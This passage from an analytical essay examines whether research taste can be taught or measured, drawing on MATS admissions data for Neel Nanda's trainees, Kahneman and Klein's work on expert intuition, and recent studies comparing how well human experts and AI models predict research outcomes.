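MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an unsigned analysis of application data, includes 23 of Nanda's 2026 trainees who were also in the regular MATS admissions process. Thirteen of them (57%) ended up on at least one mentor's ranked list of applicants, compared with 19% of all applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Eight of the 13 had failed the central screening. Perhaps mentors recognised ability that the screening had missed, but some of the rankings may have come from Nanda himself, and the sample is tiny.

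These results are impressive, but they can't show that Nanda taught anyone taste. He selects people first with a research task, where good taste is one of the things he looks for, and then with a two-week sprint. People who do well at both might have written good papers anyway. MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. This might mean that selection matters less than one would think, but Nanda's sprint probably predicts more than an application form because it is much closer to the work itself.

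Publications are also a poor measure because Nanda contributes his own judgment to the project. If he steers a pair away from a bad problem and they publish a good paper on another, the paper is evidence of his taste. Testing whether they had acquired any would require seeing what they choose after he stops helping. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar who now works for Nanda and mentors his own fellows, acknowledges this division of labour. He writes on the page for MATS's empirical track that he finds it easier to steer projects than to teach people to execute quickly from scratch.

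Getting a job also depends on more than skill. In an opt-in survey of MATS alumni in 2025, 32 respondents credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. MATS reported in 2026 that, across the whole programme, 75% of alumni who finished before that year work in AI safety or security, but this figure doesn't separate skill from those other benefits.

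A comparison group would help. Nanda could take the people who narrowly made it into the research phase and those who narrowly missed it, and a year later ask both groups to rate proposals whose outcomes he already knew. Each cohort has about eight places, so collecting enough people would take years. The groups also wouldn't stay separate. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who took part only in the exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers from their sprints.

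### Testing applicants for taste

MATS has begun to test some applicants for research taste directly. For the Summer 2026 cohort, many mentors in the empirical track opted into an exercise in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. Each applicant received a score and a grade relative to expectations.

The scores only weakly predicted which applicants mentors would want. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, covers 393 people who took the test. A randomly chosen applicant ranked by at least one mentor had a 63% chance of having a higher taste score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none, compared with 50% for guessing. The general application score did about as well, at 62%. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something that the rest of the application doesn't.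 Mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the lowest.

It is less clear whether that something is taste. The analysis compares scores with mentors' preferences, and there were no data yet on how the cohort's research turned out. A test that predicted the rankings perfectly could still reward applicants for sharing the mentors' mistakes. The 24 applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored about as high on average as the people with the top grade, so a high score is weak evidence of a person's own judgment unless MATS can rule out such help.

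MATS has nevertheless kept testing for taste. For the cohort starting in January 2027, it requires empirical applicants who pass the first stage to take one or two standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. If MATS gave fellows a comparable taste test at the end of the programme, it could at least learn whether their scores had risen.

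## Does research judgment predict results? Evidence from psychology and AI research

Nanda bases his account on his experience with his projects and students. He assumes that people can learn to tell good ideas from bad ones before anyone has tried them, and that a mentor's opinion can substitute for a result. Psychologists have long studied the first assumption in other professions, and since 2025 several groups have measured research judgment in people and AI models.

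### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning things a person can observe that have a stable relationship to what happens later. The person must also have a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions like these.

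Nanda's advice mostly concerns the second condition, feedback, but the first, predictability, can be missing even when feedback is fast. A stock trader can see within hours whether a price rose, yet Kahneman and Klein distrust traders' intuitions about individual stocks because the price should already reflect any public information that would predict it. If success on a research problem depended mostly on luck, weekly feedback wouldn't teach anyone to choose better problems.

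Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" if feedback is missing or biased. Weather forecasting is his example of a kind environment, according to the blog post *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015). Kahneman and Klein retell his example of a wicked one, in which an early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made the hunches come true. The head of a research group could fool herself in a similar way by giving her favourite projects the best students and the most computing time.

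Tactical taste, or judgment about small decisions such as the design of one experiment, meets both conditions fairly well. A researcher who copies activations from the wrong token can often find out the same day, and the same mistake will probably have the same effect next month. Strategic taste, or judgment about large decisions such as which problem to choose, may meet neither. Feedback on these decisions is rare, and it depends partly on how well the project is carried out and on what other groups publish in the meantime.

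Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and that this makes them overconfident. Financial analysts, for instance, get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, which supports their confidence, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Nanda's advice to learn the skills with fast feedback first carries the same risk. A researcher who has become good at designing experiments may feel equally sure about her choice of problem, though she has much less reason to be.

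Feedback also doesn't always reduce confidence. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. Nanda, however, finds that novices become less attached to their ideas after a few of their favourites fail. Perhaps people are persuaded more by the failure of their own projects than by statistics.

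When a field's methods change, strategic taste probably suffers more than taste in choosing experiments. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who found that experts do better when the things they judge are static. Suppose that what makes a problem good changes every three years. A researcher who does two projects a year sees how six of her choices turn out before the older results start to mislead her. If she chooses an experiment every two weeks, she gets feedback on about 75 of those choices in the same time, and much of what she learns about running clean experiments will still apply after the change.

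The psychologists' best support for learning from mentors comes from a study of nurses who could recognise life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests detected them. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs they relied on, some of which weren't in the medical literature. They then used these signs to write a course for new nurses. So people can sometimes put intuition into words and pass it on. But blood tests later confirmed these nurses' judgments, and there is rarely such a check on a mentor's intuitions about research problems.

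### Can experts tell which idea will win?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether researchers could predict results. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, and described them without the results. Twenty-five experts in natural language processing then predicted which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, each spending about nine minutes on it. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance.

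The best expert on each topic did better, with a combined 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues used the same answers to pick the best experts and to score them. There were about nine pairs per topic. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that any of these experts had good taste.

However, Wen and colleagues say the 45 pairs given to the experts were a challenging subset, and their own AI system scored 64.4% on them compared with 77% on the full set of 1,585. Experts might well beat chance on ordinary pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the experts' score is also about 15 percentage points either way. And predicting which of two methods will score higher is only part of taste, since a method can score highest on every benchmark for a problem that isn't worth solving.

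The system's success supports Nanda's first assumption. The system combined a search for related papers with a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the system couldn't have just remembered the answers. The descriptions must contain cues to which idea will work, even if experts make poor use of them.

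Kahneman and Klein would expect this when cues are weak, because a statistical method detects weak cues more easily than experts do and applies them consistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the rest.

### Ratings before and after the work

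A mentor who rates a list of ideas sees them at their most persuasive, before anyone has tried them. To measure how much this matters, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, without saying whether a person or an AI system had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Other experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones experts had given the ideas beforehand.

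| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall score | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, overall score | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers scored the AI ideas clearly higher than the human ones. Afterwards the AI ideas scored lower, although that difference wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models would propose. They are better evidence of how reviewers judge ideas, since the reviewers overrated the AI ideas much more than the human ones.

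The average effectiveness score for human ideas hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the reviewers had judged those ideas well, because an average can stay the same while the order of the ideas changes completely. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated. Among AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting even tended to seem less exciting than the others after execution.

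The first ratings may still have had some predictive value despite the weak correlations. With only 19 human and 24 AI ideas, sampling error alone could shift a correlation by about 0.4. The final scores also depend on who carried out each idea and who reviewed it. Still, a learner who trains on ratings of untested ideas may learn what makes an idea sound good rather than what makes it work.

### What one mentor's rating is worth

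If mentors can recognise good proposals, they should at least tend to prefer the same ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers independently scored each proposal, taking about six minutes, the pace L Rudolf L assumed for a mentor. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

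The preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after, when chance would give about 50%. The rate reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, about a fifth of the total. Before discussion, confidence made little difference, with 59% agreement for strong confidence and 56% for weak. A mentor's confidence may therefore be more informative after someone has challenged her view.

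These figures allow a rough estimate of how much to trust one mentor. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two mentors each recognise it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

*p*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>.

Agreement of 53% implies that each mentor is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% implies 80%. By the measure of information used earlier for noisy verdicts, about 23 independent verdicts that are 62% accurate match one perfect verdict, compared with about four that are 80% accurate. The 53% is uncertain by at least five points either way, so a single mentor's accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

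The estimate fails if mentors share a bias, such as the early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Agreement can also look more impressive than it is, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. In the study by Wen and colleagues, each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which the researchers compared to the agreement between reviewers at a leading conference. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, and the experts were no more accurate than coin tosses.

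Researchers can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to attribute 21% of disagreements to researchers weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A short conversation can fix the last two problems. Researchers may have to run the experiment to settle a disagreement about how well a technique generalises.

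A good mentor may do better than these ten researchers, because some of them had little more experience than the people Nanda teaches, and they sometimes rated proposals outside their own area. But the results still support challenging a mentor's reasons and noting how sure she remains afterwards.

### Decisions whose evidence comes late

Nobody seems to have compared how fast people learn to make research decisions when feedback loops are short and when they are long. The nearest measurement is of AI models, using Taste-Bench, a test that Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Tasteful Agent*. They built it from records of AI agents doing software engineering and machine learning research. Each question comes from a fork, a point where an agent could have gone in two directions and the record later showed which was better. The model is given the task, the work up to the fork and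 both directions, and has to choose one. The two directions are shown in both orders, and the model gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so guessing scores 25%.

The 14 models averaged 62.3% accuracy when a decisive fact was already visible at the decision point, but only 21.0% when the evidence came after a completed check or substantial further work. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% overall, and letting it reason longer made no difference.

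This fits Nanda's view that decisions with slow feedback are the hardest, but it doesn't test his explanation, which is that people get too little feedback on them to learn from. The models got no feedback during the test, and may have done badly because the information they needed didn't exist yet. If so, such a decision could be hard even for a researcher who had received feedback on many earlier ones. Pan and colleagues also took many forks from runs in which an agent had chosen the worse direction and later turned back. Models are probably prone to choosing those wrong answers, which may be why they sometimes score below chance.

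Pan and colleagues then tried to teach a smaller model better judgment. They told one copy of the model which direction had turned out better and had it write out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy to reproduce this reasoning without being told the answer. The second copy's score on tasks it had never seen rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. With its advice, another agent's success rate on 41 software tasks rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, compared with 39.0% for advice that was always correct. The advice covered forks that the researchers had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so an agent starting on a new problem would probably get less help.

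The result supports learning by imitation, but only from a teacher who knows the outcome. A mentor rating an untested idea doesn't know it. Researchers come closer to this kind of learning when a mentor explains why a finished project failed, or when they read an old paper and ask what its authors could have foreseen.

Models also seem to need explanations less than Nanda's students do. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time when trained only on which idea had won, and 71.4% when also trained to explain its choice. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%.

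Even slow feedback can serve as training data once someone has recorded it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair would receive more citations. Training raised one model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training period. Predicting citations comes closer to strategic taste than a benchmark score does, though a fad can attract citations too.

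None of this shows that people would learn the same way. A model can go through thousands of examples without tiring or forgetting the early ones, while a person learns from far fewer and depends much more on explanations. Still, at nine minutes each, a person could work through the 6,000 pairs that Wen and colleagues used for training in about 910 hours, less than half a working year. A direct test of Nanda's claim about learning from papers would be to give researchers a few hundred such pairs, show them the result after each answer, and check whether they improve on new ones.

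### What the newest models can judge

The newest models already beat human experts at one part of tactical taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed machine learning problem and had them propose one experiment after another, which a separate AI agent carried out. The best expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. Feedback on these tasks is about as fast and reliable as research feedback gets, since scoring has little noise and typically takes under ten minutes.

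Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks less kind by hiding the score and how it was computed. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency on these tasks to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The human experts also kept one advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment and so was more likely to mistake noise for a real effect. The strongest of the experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

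Language models can often predict whether a change will help, but are worse at predicting by how much. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of proposed changes. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results, and it underestimated the large effects. The study did not compare the model with humans.

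Choosing among their own ideas is harder for AI models. In *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed five small experiments at a time and ranked them before a separate agent ran them all. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had proposed first worked about as well. No person judged the results, and the models started from a paper that someone else had chosen.
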